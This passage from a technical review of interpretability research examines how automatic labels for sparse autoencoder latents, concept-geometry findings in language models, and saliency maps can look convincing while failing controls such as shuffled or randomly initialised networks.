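### How a score hides a bad label

A poor label can get an excellent score. Suppose 1,000 of the 100,000 text snippets in a collection contain the word "pitch", and a latent is active on exactly those. Of these, 200 are about music and 800 are about baseball, sales or tar. The latent is most active on the musical ones, so a language model that reads the top examples labels it "musical pitch".

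All 200 snippets that fit the label activate the latent, so precision is 200/200 = 1. Only 200 of the 1,000 activating snippets fit the label, so recall is 200/1,000 = 0.2. The result of a test depends on which snippets go into it:

| Snippets in the test | How often the label gives the right prediction |
|---|---|
| Five strongest and five random | 10 out of 10, in about 96 percent of tests |
| Equal numbers of active (from the whole range) and inactive | 60 percent |
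| The whole collection | 99.2 percent |

In the first test, the label fails only if one of the five random snippets is about baseball, sales or tar, which happens about 4 percent of the time (1 − 0.992⁵). According to Huang and colleagues, GPT-4's score uses this mix of five top and five random examples. In the second test, the label correctly classifies all the inactive snippets but only a fifth of the active ones. Accuracy over the whole collection looks very high because the latent is inactive on 99 percent of it.

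Sampling from the whole range of activity exposes labels that are too narrow, as it did for the "buffer" latent that Paulo and colleagues studied, but not labels that are too broad. Huang and colleagues give the example of a neuron that is active only on "2000" but is labeled "year 2000 and 2001". The label has perfect recall but a precision of only 0.5, and random snippets will rarely reveal the error because they hardly ever include "2001".

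### Searching for counterexamples

The remedy for broad labels is to test them on sentences that resemble the activating text but do not activate the latent. In *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations*, Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi (2025) use such sentences instead of random negative examples. For the neuron above, they would probably include some with "2001".

They report that automatic labels tend to be too broad and to overlook latents with several meanings. Bills and colleagues had also noticed overly broad labels. They found that scores rose when GPT-4 proposed possible counterexamples and revised its explanation after seeing how the neuron responded to them. Ma and colleagues go further by splitting each label into components and refining it step by step along a tree of candidates. *Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Reasoning Features in Language Models* (2026) uses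 counterexamples to test latents that supposedly represent reasoning.

*Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) tests whether a latent activates on new texts that resemble its known activating examples. A language model reads those examples and writes similar texts, and the latent's sensitivity is the share of new texts that activate it. Some latents with an easily readable pattern had low sensitivity, meaning they did not activate on much of the text that seemed to fit. Human raters checked that the new texts resembled the old ones.

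In the preliminary experiments, when the researchers also gave the language model the latent's automatic label, the texts it wrote became less likely to activate the latent. The label apparently drew the writing away from whatever the latent responded to.

### Coffee and coffins

In *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (January 2026), Raphael Ronge, Markus Maier and Frederick Eberhardt tried to reproduce two claims from Anthropic's 2024 paper *Scaling Monosemanticity*. The claims were that sparse autoencoders produce interpretable features in large models, and that researchers can use these features to steer a model. Anthropic had worked on its own Claude 3 Sonnet, while Ronge and colleagues used Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, with a public dictionary of 32,768 latents for each of its 32 layers.

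The researchers reproduced the basic results. A latent in layer 18 labelled "mentions of coffee and related terms" was active on coffee words in English, German and Japanese. Its activity rose steadily across four groups of sentences, from ones about quantum physics to ones about cappuccino. When they amplified it, the model's continuation of "My favorite drink is" changed from a margarita to coffee. Latents they found for more abstract things, such as regret and hypothetical statements, also behaved as labelled.

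The coffin result involves a different latent, in layer 29, labelled "references to coffee". It responds to the letters "coff", including in "coffin". Suppressing it made the model write "casket" in a sentence about a funeral. This result agreed with what the latent responds to and contradicted its label. Similarly, a latent labelled as being about Morocco responded to "morsel" and "morals", and one labelled "references to exposure to hazards or influential experiences" responded to exposure in photography.

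The labels were also poor at telling latents apart. Layer 18 had five latents with coffee in their labels, and the researchers wrote a list of ten words or phrases to suit each one. If the labels were informative, each latent should have responded to its own list more strongly than the other four latents did. This happened for two of the five lists, while guessing would get one right on average. Three latents in different layers shared the label "references to coffee" but responded to different parts of the same text and had different effects when amplified.

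These examples contradict the assumption that users can reliably predict a latent's behavior from its label. The study gives no failure rates, and Ronge and colleagues say they lacked the resources to make it representative. They argue that a few easily found failures are enough to cause concern about using the method for safety. That seems fair for safety-critical uses, but it leaves open how common bad labels are.

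### One label for 101 latents

Repeated labels, as in the coffee example, are common. In *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, McCann (2026) reanalysed 722 latents from Gemma 2 2B and the much smaller Pythia 70M. Experts had labelled these latents by hand for an earlier project on circuits, the chains of latents through which a network produces a behaviour. The experts used only 235 distinct labels, and 82.1 percent of the latents shared a label with at least one other. The most common label, "plural nouns", appeared 101 times, at 18 different places in the two models.

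McCann also measured how precisely a label identifies its latent. Picking out one of 722 latents takes log₂ 722 ≈ 9.5 bits of information, and the labels supply 6.65 bits on average. The missing 2.85 bits leave a reader with the equivalent of about seven candidates (2^2.85 ≈ 7.2).

The labels may still be correct. All 101 latents might respond to plural nouns, and a network may well represent plurality in many layers. The project had also labelled many latents from one area of grammar, which inflates the overlap. The corpus contains no automatic labels, and McCann expects those to collide at least as often but did not test this. The paper also gives a total of 722 latents, but it lists 470 from one model and 277 from the other with one duplicate, which would make 746.

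Still, the finding exposes a gap in the usual scores, which test a label against one latent at a time. If "plural nouns" fits two latents equally well, it can score highly for both. McCann proposes a discrimination score. For each latent, a language model would see the label and two texts, one that activates only that latent and one that activates only a similar latent, and choose the text that fits the label better. A label that fits both latents would score about 0.5. McCann has not yet run this test.

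### Finding out why labels fail

A label may be bad because the model that wrote it missed the pattern, or because the latent has no describable pattern. In *DECODE*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) built a tool to distinguish these cases. For each latent, it shows 20 examples from across the range of activity, labels from three different language models, and three scores for each label. Three interpretability researchers each spent about two hours using the tool to sort latents by hand from one dictionary for Gemma 2 9B, and a classifier extended their judgements to the rest of the dictionary's 16,384 latents.

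By this count, 45 to 51 percent of the latents had good labels. Another 43 to 46 percent responded to text with no common pattern, so no label could have been right. The language models missed a visible pattern in only 5 to 9 percent. If that is roughly correct, better labelling would fix few of the failures, and the dictionary is the main problem.

The exact percentages are unreliable because each researcher assigned final categories by hand to only 85 to 106 latents, and the classifier's extensions of those categories agreed poorly with a reference set labelled by one of the tool's developers and a language model. A more informative result is that, on the reference set, a rule using only scores and other automatic measures accepted 58 percent of the patternless latents as well-explained.

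Seeing a label first can also influence an expert. One of the three researchers read the suggested labels before the examples. This researcher rejected the label "missing" for one latent after finding few matches, but later looked more closely and found phrases that did fit, such as "citation omitted". The researcher reversed three judgements for such reasons, while the two who studied the examples first showed no such effect. Three people are too few to establish a rule, but in this case a suggested name changed what someone looked for.

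### Labels as hypotheses

Defenders of automatic labels can reply that the labels are only hypotheses, and Lamsiyah and colleagues treat them that way. Huang and colleagues criticize GPT-4's labels but think they can be useful for exploring hypotheses. They want anyone who bases decisions on the labels to know the error rates.

*When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* recounts how a team at Anthropic described automatic labels as hypotheses in 2024 and then tested them by steering. Steering latents with labels about discrimination affected outputs related to discrimination, but did not necessarily increase or decrease discrimination in predictable ways. The labels identified the topic but could not be relied on to predict the direction of the effect.

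McCann argues that other research, on circuits, steering and model auditing, is less careful and often treats a label as the name of a definite thing. McCann cites examples but gives no count, so it is hard to say how common this is. A pipeline that keeps only the short label also discards any caveats recorded in the notes. In the corpus of 722 latents, 70 came with notes, and 39 of those notes qualified the label with words such as "mostly" or "sometimes".

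Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, point out that a label drawn from activating text describes when a latent is active but not what it changes in the network. Without using example text, they calculate from the network's weights which output tokens a latent should promote, then remove the latent to see whether those tokens become less likely.

In 88 to 100 percent of pairs in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, removing a latent with a coherent set of predicted tokens changed the score of its top token more than removing a comparison latent did. Liu and Deng chose their own thresholds for coherence, and only about a quarter of the latents in the two Gemma 2 models they studied met them. The others may still do something useful that a list of words would not reveal, such as directing the model's attention between tokens.

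## Shapes of concepts that also appear for nonsense categories

Researchers also study how the directions for related concepts are arranged. If a model has learned that dogs are mammals and mammals are animals, the hierarchy might appear as a regular pattern of angles. Park, Choe and colleagues (2024) derived such a pattern mathematically in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* and reported finding it in Google's Gemma 2B and Meta's Llama 3 8B. The paper won first prize at an interpretability workshop in 2024 and was presented as a talk at ICLR, a major machine learning conference, in 2025. In December 2024, Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues showed in *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* that nonsense categories produce the same pattern.

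### Right angles and simplices

To predict the next token, a language model takes the inner product of its final activation and a stored vector for each token in its vocabulary, called the token's unembedding vector. It does this by multiplying the matching coordinates and adding up the results. The larger the inner product, the more likely the token. Gemma 2B has about 256,000 unembedding vectors, each with 2,048 numbers, and Park and colleagues looked for concepts among them.

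Two vectors are orthogonal, or at right angles, if their inner product is zero. This depends on how the space is scaled. Stretching the space of token vectors and shrinking the space of activations to match leaves every prediction unchanged, but it changes the angles. Park and colleagues therefore needed a reason to prefer one scaling. They wanted one in which concepts that can vary independently, such as a person's sex and the language of the text, are at right angles. They estimated it with a step called whitening:

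g(y) = Cov(γ)^(−1/2) (γ(y) − E[γ])

Here γ(y) is the unembedding vector of token y, E[γ] is the average of these vectors over the vocabulary, and Cov(γ) is their covariance matrix, which measures how much they vary in each direction. The formula subtracts the average and then rescales the space so that the vectors vary equally in all directions.

The researchers then computed a vector ℓ for each concept. For "mammal", they collected mammal words and looked for a direction along which those words all have about the same position and other words are near zero. ℓ points in that direction, and its length is the average position of the mammal words along it, so ℓ is close to the average of their vectors.

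The first claim is that hierarchy appears as orthogonality:

ℓ_animal · (ℓ_mammal − ℓ_animal) = 0

Under the theorem, the vector for "mammal" is the vector for "animal" plus a part at right angles to it. The reasoning is that pushing a model towards animals in general should not change the odds of a mammal relative to a bird. The theorem also states that the animal vector and the difference between the animal and plant vectors are both at right angles to the difference between the mammal and bird vectors.

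The second claim is that the vectors for a set of alternatives, such as mammals, birds, fish and reptiles, are the corners of a simplex. A simplex with three corners is a triangle, one with four is a tetrahedron, and each further corner adds a dimension.

Park and colleagues tested the first claim on WordNet, a database that arranges English words in a hierarchy. They used 593 noun categories and 364 verb categories, each with at least 50 words in Gemma's vocabulary. The cosine between the parent vector and the child-minus-parent vector was close to zero, as predicted. (The cosine is the inner product divided by both lengths, so it is 0 at right angles and 1 for vectors that point the same way.)

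### Toasters, penguins and an untrained matrix

Golechha and colleagues ran the original code on other words. Their work expands an earlier post, *The Geometry of Feelings and Nonsense in Large Language Models*, which introduced two new sets of categories. One set grouped emotion words under headings such as joy and sadness. The other set had five nonsense categories of about 100 unrelated words each, the first of which included "toaster", "penguin", "jelly", "cactus" and "submarine".

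The plots for both sets showed the same right angles as the plots for animals, and the nonsense categories also formed simplices. Both shapes appeared again when the researchers returned to the animal words and replaced Gemma's unembedding vectors with random, untrained ones.

The emotion test is the least convincing of the three. Golechha and colleagues argue that joy and sadness are opposites, so their vectors should point in opposite directions and not be orthogonal. But in Park and colleagues' theory, words outside a category should have position zero along its vector, so joy words should be at zero along the sadness vector. Opposites also tend to appear in similar sentences, so there is little reason to expect a model to represent them with opposite vectors. The nonsense categories and the random matrix are much more convincing tests, because neither contains any hierarchy that a model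 could have learned.

### Why right angles are so common

In a space with many dimensions, two random directions are almost always nearly orthogonal. Suppose two unit vectors point in random directions in n dimensions. Each vector's squared coordinates add up to 1, so each square averages 1/n. The product of two matching coordinates averages zero and has variance 1/n². The inner product is the sum of n such products, so it has variance 1/n and standard deviation 1/√n.

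For Gemma's 2,048 dimensions, this is 1/√2048 ≈ 0.022. About two thirds of random pairs are therefore within 1.3 degrees of a right angle.

Whitening moves any vocabulary towards this baseline. After whitening, a token vector's squared length averages n, and the inner product of two random tokens is typically around √n, so the ratio is again around 1/√n. This holds whether the vectors come from a trained model or a random number generator. Particular pairs, such as "dog" and "cat", can still be much closer than two random tokens.

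With no more tokens than dimensions, whitening can go further and make the token vectors exactly orthogonal. Golechha and colleagues illustrate this with a vocabulary of six tokens, a to f, in six dimensions. They invent a hierarchy in which a, b and c are "bleggs" and d, e and f are "rubes". Among the bleggs, a is a "lant", b is a "nant" and c is a "blip". After whitening, the token vectors can serve as the six axes of the space, and each concept's vector is the average of its tokens:

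- blegg = (1/3, 1/3, 1/3, 0, 0, 0)
- rube = (0, 0, 0, 1/3, 1/3, 1/3)
- lant = (1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0)
- nant = (0, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0)

The predictions of the theorem then hold exactly:

| Predicted to be orthogonal | Inner product |
|---|---|
| blegg and (lant − blegg) | (1/3)(2/3) − (1/3)(1/3) − (1/3)(1/3) = 0 |
| blegg and (lant − nant) | 1/3 − 1/3 = 0 |
| (blegg − rube) and (lant − nant) | 1/3 − 1/3 = 0 |

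(Golechha and colleagues add the token vectors instead of averaging them, which would make the first result −2. Averaging follows from Park and colleagues' definition of a concept vector's length, and it repairs the example.)

Any other assignment of the six letters would work just as well. The theorem is valid, but its conclusion also holds for made-up hierarchies, so observing it in a model is poor evidence that the model has learned a hierarchy. Gemma has far more tokens than dimensions, so the relations hold only approximately there, with errors that Golechha and colleagues expect to be on the order of 1/√n.

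The cosine in the first row of the table is zero because the lant's token is also one of the blegg tokens, so the overlap between the two averages exactly offsets the subtraction of blegg. Nested word lists produce this right angle whether or not the words have anything in common. Near-orthogonality alone would not produce it. If "lant" and "blegg" were unrelated vectors of equal length, the cosine between lant − blegg and blegg would be about −0.71.

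Simplices form under even weaker conditions. Three points form a triangle unless they lie on one line, and four form a tetrahedron unless they lie in one plane. A handful of vectors in 2,048 dimensions will practically never be arranged that way. Park and colleagues prove that the alternatives in a natural category form a simplex, but their proof doesn't show that only natural categories do.

Whitening may well still be useful for finding concepts. Park and colleagues report that the parent–child right angles disappear without it, and *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (2025) reports that a dictionary trained on unwhitened unembedding vectors had no coherent latents. But the null model has to be whitened too.

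### Real words against shuffled words

The final version of Park and colleagues' paper addresses the critique's concern without citing the critique. Its main control shuffles the unembedding vectors among the tokens, so that "dog" might receive the vector for "Tuesday". This preserves the WordNet hierarchy and the set of vectors but destroys the link between them, so every category becomes a nonsense category. The slides for the paper's ICLR presentation (Choe, Veitch and colleagues, 2025) show the cosines between real concept vectors next to those between shuffled ones.

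| Measurement | Real vectors | Shuffled vectors |
|---|---|---|
| Position of new category words along the concept's vector (prediction: 1) | near 1 | near 0 |
| Cosine between sibling concepts, such as mammal and bird | substantial | near 0 |
| Cosine between parent and child-minus-parent, using all words | near 0 | near 0 |
| The same cosine, with a separate 70 percent of words for each concept | near 0 | about −0.2 |

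The first two rows are good evidence that the model's vectors reflect meaning. For the first, the researchers computed each concept's vector from 70 percent of its words and checked where the other 30 percent fell. Only the real categories passed this test, so mammal words do share a direction. For the second, sibling concepts share a component in the real model but not in the shuffled vectors.

The third row supports the critique. Shuffled categories show the same right angles as real ones, and an appendix to the paper derives this from the nesting of word lists. In its arbitrary example, the "child" contains "dog", "sandwich" and "running", and the "parent" adds "France", "scientist" and "diamond".

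Park and colleagues rely on the fourth row as evidence that the right angles reflect meaning. Choosing a separate 70 percent of the words for each concept breaks the exact nesting. The real cosines stayed near zero, while the shuffled ones moved to about −0.2, roughly nine times in magnitude the 0.022 expected between random directions.

However, unrelated token vectors should also give a cosine of about −0.2 here. Suppose that all token vectors are orthogonal with length one, that a parent has N words, and that each concept's vector is the average of a separately drawn 70 percent of its words. The parent's inner product with the child is then 1/N on average, which is smaller than its inner product with itself, 1/(0.7N), so its inner product with child-minus-parent is negative. The cosine is about −0.24 if the child has half of the parent's words and −0.16 if it has a quarter.

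A real category avoids this because its words have something in common, so any large sample of them gives nearly the same vector. The fourth row therefore mostly repeats the finding of the first. Once a category's words share a direction, the features that distinguish its members will probably be nearly orthogonal to that direction, because most directions are.

Another control replaced each parent with a randomly chosen concept. The cosine was then far from zero, which Park and colleagues took as a sign that the right angles were not just a product of high dimensions. But two unrelated vectors would give the −0.71 calculated above, so this control would have given the same result in a model with no hierarchy.

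An intervention in the paper has a similar weakness. Adding the difference between "animal" and "plant" to Gemma's final activation raised the scores of animal words relative to plant words by 5.13 on average, and changed the scores of reptiles relative to mammals by only −0.06. Park and colleagues point out that the change is the same for every context, because it depends only on the added vector and the token vectors. The intervention therefore measures the same geometry again, on the words that defined the concepts, rather than testing causation. The nonsense categories would give the same pattern, since adding blegg − rube raises the score of a relative to d and doesn't change the score of a relative to b.

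So the controls answer only part of the critique. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* describes the results in its abstract as "trivially true in high-dimensional spaces". That is fair for the simplices and for the right angles measured with all words, but too sweeping for all of the results, since random words do not share a direction that extends to new members. The critique does refute the claim that right angles and simplices are themselves signs of how a model encodes hierarchy and natural categories.

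### Later studies of concept geometry

Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, observed that words close together in WordNet tend to appear near each other in text, and that this tendency falls off roughly exponentially with distance in the hierarchy. From this alone, they derived the directions along which a family of concepts should vary most. In their example of living things, the first direction is roughly constant, the second separates plants from animals, and the next two make finer distinctions, such as between birds and fish or flowers and trees.

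They tested this on many small WordNet trees of 15 concepts each, using vectors from Gemma 2B and from word2vec, an older method that learns one vector per word from nearby words. In both cases, the real vectors matched the predicted directions substantially better than vectors with shuffled labels did. The finding also held without whitening. Unlike a simplex, this order of splits would be unlikely to arise from a random set of categories.

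Nava and Wyart then applied Park and colleagues' parent–child test to vectors built from their fitted formula for co-occurrence, without a language model. The cosines were again close to zero, even when they used a separate 70 percent of the words for each concept. They conclude that the hierarchical geometry is real but need not come from a mechanism devoted to hierarchy, because word statistics are enough to produce it. Their theory covers word2vec, though, and they have not extended it to language model training.

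Shang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement Geometry Captures Platonic Shared Reality Across Models and Modalities*, tested whether the step from one concept to another, say from "cat" to "dog", points the same way across 44 vision and language models after a rotation aligns them. The average cosine was 0.91 between language models and 0.73 between vision models. It was near zero between randomly initialised networks, measured on individual images and captions, so the agreement comes from training.

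The same study reports that parent vectors are orthogonal to child-minus-parent vectors, but its main text gives no random or shuffled comparison for that result. It also reports that siblings point away from each other once the parent is subtracted, with an average cosine of about −0.30. Subtracting the parent may produce some of this effect for any set of categories. If a parent's vector is the average of its children's vectors, the children's differences from it add up to zero, and four children at equal distances from the parent would have an average cosine of −1/3.

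## Interpretable features in networks that were never trained

Golechha and colleagues replaced one matrix of a model with random numbers. The same control can cover an entire network, and research on image classifiers made it well known in 2018. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025), Heap, Lawson and colleagues applied it to sparse autoencoders. Autoencoders for random language models often got interpretation scores close to those for trained models, although the latents from random models were mostly much simpler.

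### Saliency maps that barely depended on the network

A saliency map is meant to show which parts of an image mattered most to a classifier's decision. The simplest kind shows the gradient, which measures how much the score for a class such as "bird" would change if each pixel changed slightly. Other methods modify the gradient to get a cleaner picture. Guided Backprop, for example, discards negative values while calculating backwards through the network.

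People often judged these saliency maps by whether they looked right. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether the maps depended on the network at all. They took Inception v3, a network trained to recognise objects in photographs, and replaced its weights with random values in 17 stages, starting from the output end, until nothing it had learned was left. They redrew the maps after each stage.

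The plain gradient maps changed, as they should, and so did those from GradCAM, which works from the network's last convolutional layer. Maps from Guided Backprop barely changed at any stage, and neither did those from Guided GradCAM, which combines Guided Backprop with GradCAM. With two other methods, the outline of a bird remained visible after several stages. But the distinction between pixels that counted for "bird" and pixels that counted against it disappeared almost at once, which someone looking only at the outline would have missed.

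In a second test, the researchers shuffled the labels of the training images. The networks memorised more than 95 percent of the shuffled labels but classified new images no better than chance. Guided Backprop still highlighted most of a handwritten digit, as if the network had learned to recognise it.

Edges made up much of what these maps showed. An edge detector, which uses no network, produced strikingly similar pictures. Adebayo and colleagues explained why for a network with a single layer of 3 × 3 filters. The gradient at a pixel depends only on which of the nearby units are on. In a uniform area the same units are on everywhere, so the gradient is constant. At an edge the pattern changes, so the pixel stands out. This happens with random filters too. The researchers warned that confirmation bias may lead people who see edges highlighted in a plausible place to take them for an explanation.

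### Objections to the saliency test

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argued that the choice of task confounds the test, because the task determines both what the network learns and which images the researchers test it on. Suppose every photograph shows a bird against a plain sky. A map of the edges and a map of what the network learned would both highlight the bird, so they could look alike even if the method was sensitive to the weights. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) concludes that a failed test shows only that a method can produce something resembling an explanation from an untrained network for some tasks. It does not show that the method ignores the weights in general.

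In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) objected to using the randomization test to rank methods. A method that outputs pure noise would do extremely well, because methods score higher when their maps change more, and two noise maps have nothing in common. Guided Backprop did badly on this test but clearly beat the gradient methods on another, which blurs parts of an image and checks whether the prediction changes most where the map is brightest.

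They also showed that randomising from the output end leaves a lot intact. If the early layers don't respond to a patch of grass, no later layer can, whether its weights are trained or random. An accurate map should therefore leave the grass dark in both cases, so the two maps should be somewhat similar. Binder and colleagues did not dispute that a good map should depend on the weights, but they argued that a method can fail the test for other reasons, one of which is that the randomised network still shares something with the original.

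### Five versions of one language model

Bricken and colleagues had already trained a dictionary on a language model with random weights in 2023. Many of the dictionary's latents responded to single tokens such as "span" and "file", and the researchers could not make much sense of the rest. Interpretation scores clearly separated the random model from the trained one, but both models had only one layer.

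Heap and colleagues used deeper models from the Pythia family, in five sizes from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They compared five versions of each:

- **Trained**: the ordinary model.
- **Re-randomised, embeddings kept**: random weights, except for the trained vectors that represent tokens at the input and output.
- **Re-randomised, embeddings included**: random weights throughout.
- **Step 0**: the model's actual starting weights, saved before training began.
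- **Noise control**: the trained model, but with fresh random noise in place of each input token's vector, so that "dog" gets a different vector every time it appears.

For the two re-randomised versions, the researchers drew each matrix's new weights from a normal distribution with the same mean and variance as its trained weights. This preserves the overall scale of the trained weights, which can be quite different from the scale at step 0.

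They then trained a separate TopK dictionary for each version and layer they studied, on 100 million tokens of text. They covered every layer in the smaller models, every second layer at 1 billion parameters and every fourth at 6.9 billion. Each dictionary had 64 latents per activation dimension, or 262,144 for the largest model, whose activations have 4,096 dimensions. In each dictionary, 32 latents were active at a time.

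They picked 100 latents at random from each dictionary. Llama 3.1 70B wrote a label for each one and then took the fuzzing test. The score is the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), which is the probability that the scorer ranks a randomly chosen snippet with correct marks above a randomly chosen one with wrong marks, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

### Scores by model size and layer

In the 70-million-parameter model, the random versions scored relatively poorly, which agrees with the earlier one-layer result. The gap narrowed as the models grew. At 410 million parameters, the scores did not distinguish trained from random versions, and at 6.9 billion their curves overlapped. Scores generally fell with depth in the three smaller models but not in the 1-billion-parameter model. Scores rose with model size for every version except the noise control, which stayed near chance. Heap and colleagues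 suggest that the larger dictionaries have more specific latents, which are easier to describe.

The noise control is very easy to beat, so the random networks look good by comparison. Its activations contain practically no information about which words are in the text, so no label could predict them. A result well above this control shows that a network passes on information about its input, which even a random network does.

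Most of the results appear only as curves, but an appendix gives exact values for two randomly sampled latents at each of eight layers of the largest model. Each number in the table is an average over eight of these latents. The last two columns show token entropy, which measures how many different tokens a latent responds to.

| Version of Pythia 6.9B | Score, layers 0–12 | Score, layers 16–28 | Entropy, layers 0–12 | Entropy, layers 16–28 |
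|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.14 | 0.52 |
| Re-randomised, embeddings kept | 0.83 | 0.90 | 0.16 | 0.07 |
| Re-randomised, embeddings included | 0.85 | 0.88 | 0.11 | 0.07 |
| Step 0 | 0.81 | 0.87 | 0.08 | 0.09 |
| Noise control | 0.51 | 0.47 | 0.56 | 0.52 |

The trained model does a little better in the first half and a little worse in the second, but eight latents are too few to conclude much from either difference. Keeping the trained embeddings seems to matter little, which suggests that the random networks' good scores don't come mainly from trained embeddings giving related words similar vectors.

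Other common measures of dictionary quality had the same weakness. One is explained variance, the share of the variation in the activations that the dictionary reproduces. On these measures, the random versions generally scored closer to the trained model than to the noise control.

The researchers also checked whether their results depended on their settings. They got similar results when they trained dictionaries on a billion tokens for two model sizes, and when they varied the dictionary size for the 160-million-parameter model. For the 1-billion-parameter model, they trained a much smaller dictionary, with two latents per dimension and only four active at a time. It reconstructed the activations clearly worse, but its interpretation scores were about the same. The scores are sensitive to some defects, however, since they dropped sharply in the deeper layers when the researchers trained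 a dictionary on only a million tokens.

### Token entropy

Heap and colleagues had expected random networks to yield simple latents tied to particular words, and trained networks to yield more abstract ones as well. To measure this, they took the examples on which a latent was most active and calculated what share pₜ of its total activation fell on each distinct token t. The entropy of these shares is:

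H = −Σₜ pₜ log pₜ

If all the activation falls on one token, p = 1 for that token and H = 0. If the activation is split equally among four tokens, H = log 4, and H rises further as the activation spreads over more tokens. The values in the appendix range from 0 to 0.74.

This measure did separate the networks. Entropy rose with depth in the trained models but stayed low in the random ones. All eight latents the appendix shows from layers 16 to 28 of the trained 6.9-billion-parameter model have an entropy above 0.4, while none of the 24 from the same layers of the random versions exceeds 0.16. There is no such gap in the first half of the model, so a latent from an early layer of the trained model may be no more complex than one from a random network.

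High entropy alone doesn't distinguish a trained model, because the noise control also had high values. Its latents responded to scattered tokens for no describable reason. Training produces latents that respond to many different tokens *and* have labels that predict those responses. One latent in layer 20 of the trained model responds to the beginnings of surnames, including those of Angelina Jolie and Lena Dunham. It has an entropy of 0.64 and a score of 0.90. Heap and colleagues plotted both quantities for every latent they sampled from this model. In the random versions, latents with higher entropy tended to have lower scores. The relationship was weaker in the trained version, where some latents were high on both.

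Heap and colleagues are careful not to call entropy a direct measure of abstractness, and it can clearly mislead. A latent that is active on "bank" only in passages about rivers depends on context, but its entropy is zero. A latent that responds to six unrelated words has higher entropy but is not abstract at all. The calculation also uses only the strongest examples. Still, it takes very little compute, and a dictionary in which nearly every latent has an entropy near zero is probably little more than a list of tokens.

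Individual examples show how the score goes wrong. In layer 28 of a random network, one latent responds to the ampersand. The labelling model described it correctly, and the latent scored a perfect 1.00. In the same layer of the trained network, all five printed examples for one latent concern the company Procter & Gamble. Its label describes "short sequences of characters that appear to be fragments of words", and it scored 0.71. This second latent looks more like a concept but scored lower, at least partly because the labelling model missed the pattern.

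High scores did not guarantee sensible labels either. One latent in a random network has the label "polite expressions of gratitude" and a score of 0.95, but its five printed examples all contain the letters "cou", as in "couple" and the French "Parcourez". The label may have come from other examples, since latents in these networks often respond to several unrelated tokens. Another label in the same network groups "core", "literature", "meals" and "fog" as things that are "central or fundamental".

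### Why a random network has structure to find

Heap and colleagues suggest two explanations without choosing between them. Text may already have a sparse structure that random networks preserve, or random networks may create sparse structure themselves.

Token identity illustrates the first explanation. It is a sparse feature because most words are absent from most sentences. In a random network, each token still has its own fixed vector, and in thousands of dimensions those vectors are nearly orthogonal. Every layer adds its output to the activation it receives, so part of the token's original vector remains in later activations. Pythia's vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens, and the largest dictionary could give each one five latents of its own.

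To illustrate how sparse structure might survive, the researchers built a tiny example with three features whose values were usually small but occasionally very large. They used a random matrix to compress the three features into two dimensions, then passed the result through a small network with random weights. They then mapped the output back to three dimensions to compare it with the original features.

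The researchers used a larger toy model to test whether random networks can also create sparsity. They generated data from 512 features packed into 256 dimensions, with about five active at a time. With a suitable sparsity penalty, an autoencoder recovered these features almost perfectly. They then passed the data through a random two-layer network and trained another autoencoder on the output. The original directions no longer applied to this output, so they measured how sparse a description could be for a given reconstruction quality. For comparison, they did the same with Gaussian noise, which has no features to find.

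Before passing through the random network, the data with real features could be described much more sparsely than the noise. Afterwards the difference was only slight, which suggests that the output of a random network is fairly sparse whatever the input. The researchers also tried GloVe, a set of vectors for individual words. The gap between real word vectors and noise was smaller even before the random network, and both became easier to describe sparsely after passing through it.

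Sparsity created by the network itself could explain why dictionaries reconstruct the activations of random networks well, but it probably can't explain the high interpretation scores. If a network turns noise into sparse activations, those activations are still unrelated to the words in the text, so no label based on words could predict them. The scores must depend mainly on the input information that the network passes on. These are toy models, though, and Heap and colleagues leave the mechanism to future work.

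### The score or the latents

The first version of the paper appeared in January 2025 as *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*. Some readers took it as evidence against sparse autoencoders in general. *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, calls it the "SAE = dead salmon news".

Several people in that discussion blamed the evaluation instead. One pointed out that a latent that responds to a single token is the easiest kind to label, because "activates on this token" is the whole explanation. Another was willing to bet that latents from random networks are much worse than those from trained ones. The entropy results support both points. They also show that the latents changed when Heap and colleagues randomised the language models, although the average score stayed similar. By contrast, some of the saliency maps hardly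 changed when Adebayo and colleagues randomised the classifier.

In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues tested four kinds of interpretation score, including fuzzing, on two models and found that choices about the scoring procedure account for most of the variation in the results. This makes it risky to compare scores from different papers, and it is another reason not to treat the score as a fixed property of a latent. Those choices can't explain why the random networks did well here, since Heap and colleagues used one procedure for every version.

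Latents from random networks can still correspond to real patterns in the activations. One that responds to "vegetables" does so because the network carries the token's identity from layer to layer. Heap and colleagues acknowledge that a dictionary might be describing this simple computation faithfully. It would still be a mistake to attribute the pattern to training.

The paper appeared at ICLR in 2026 under a new title, *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, which makes a narrower claim and fits the evidence better. The experiments show that a high average score doesn't establish that a dictionary has found something the network learned. Dictionaries for trained networks may still contain learned features, and in other comparisons, such as one on transformers trained on chess games, trained networks clearly outperformed random ones. The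 experiments also don't undermine evidence from interventions. Bricken and colleagues' Arabic latent affected how well the model predicted Arabic text, and there is no equivalent result for a random network, which predicts everything badly.

Even if the score is at fault, some doubt remains about the latents, because for most of them an automatic score is the only evidence that the label means anything. Heap and colleagues recommend comparing every dictionary with one from a randomised network and reporting some measure of abstractness alongside the usual scores. Their control does not show how much a dictionary gains from learning its directions, so *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* keeps the trained network and uses random directions in the dictionary.

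## Dictionaries with random directions that score almost as well

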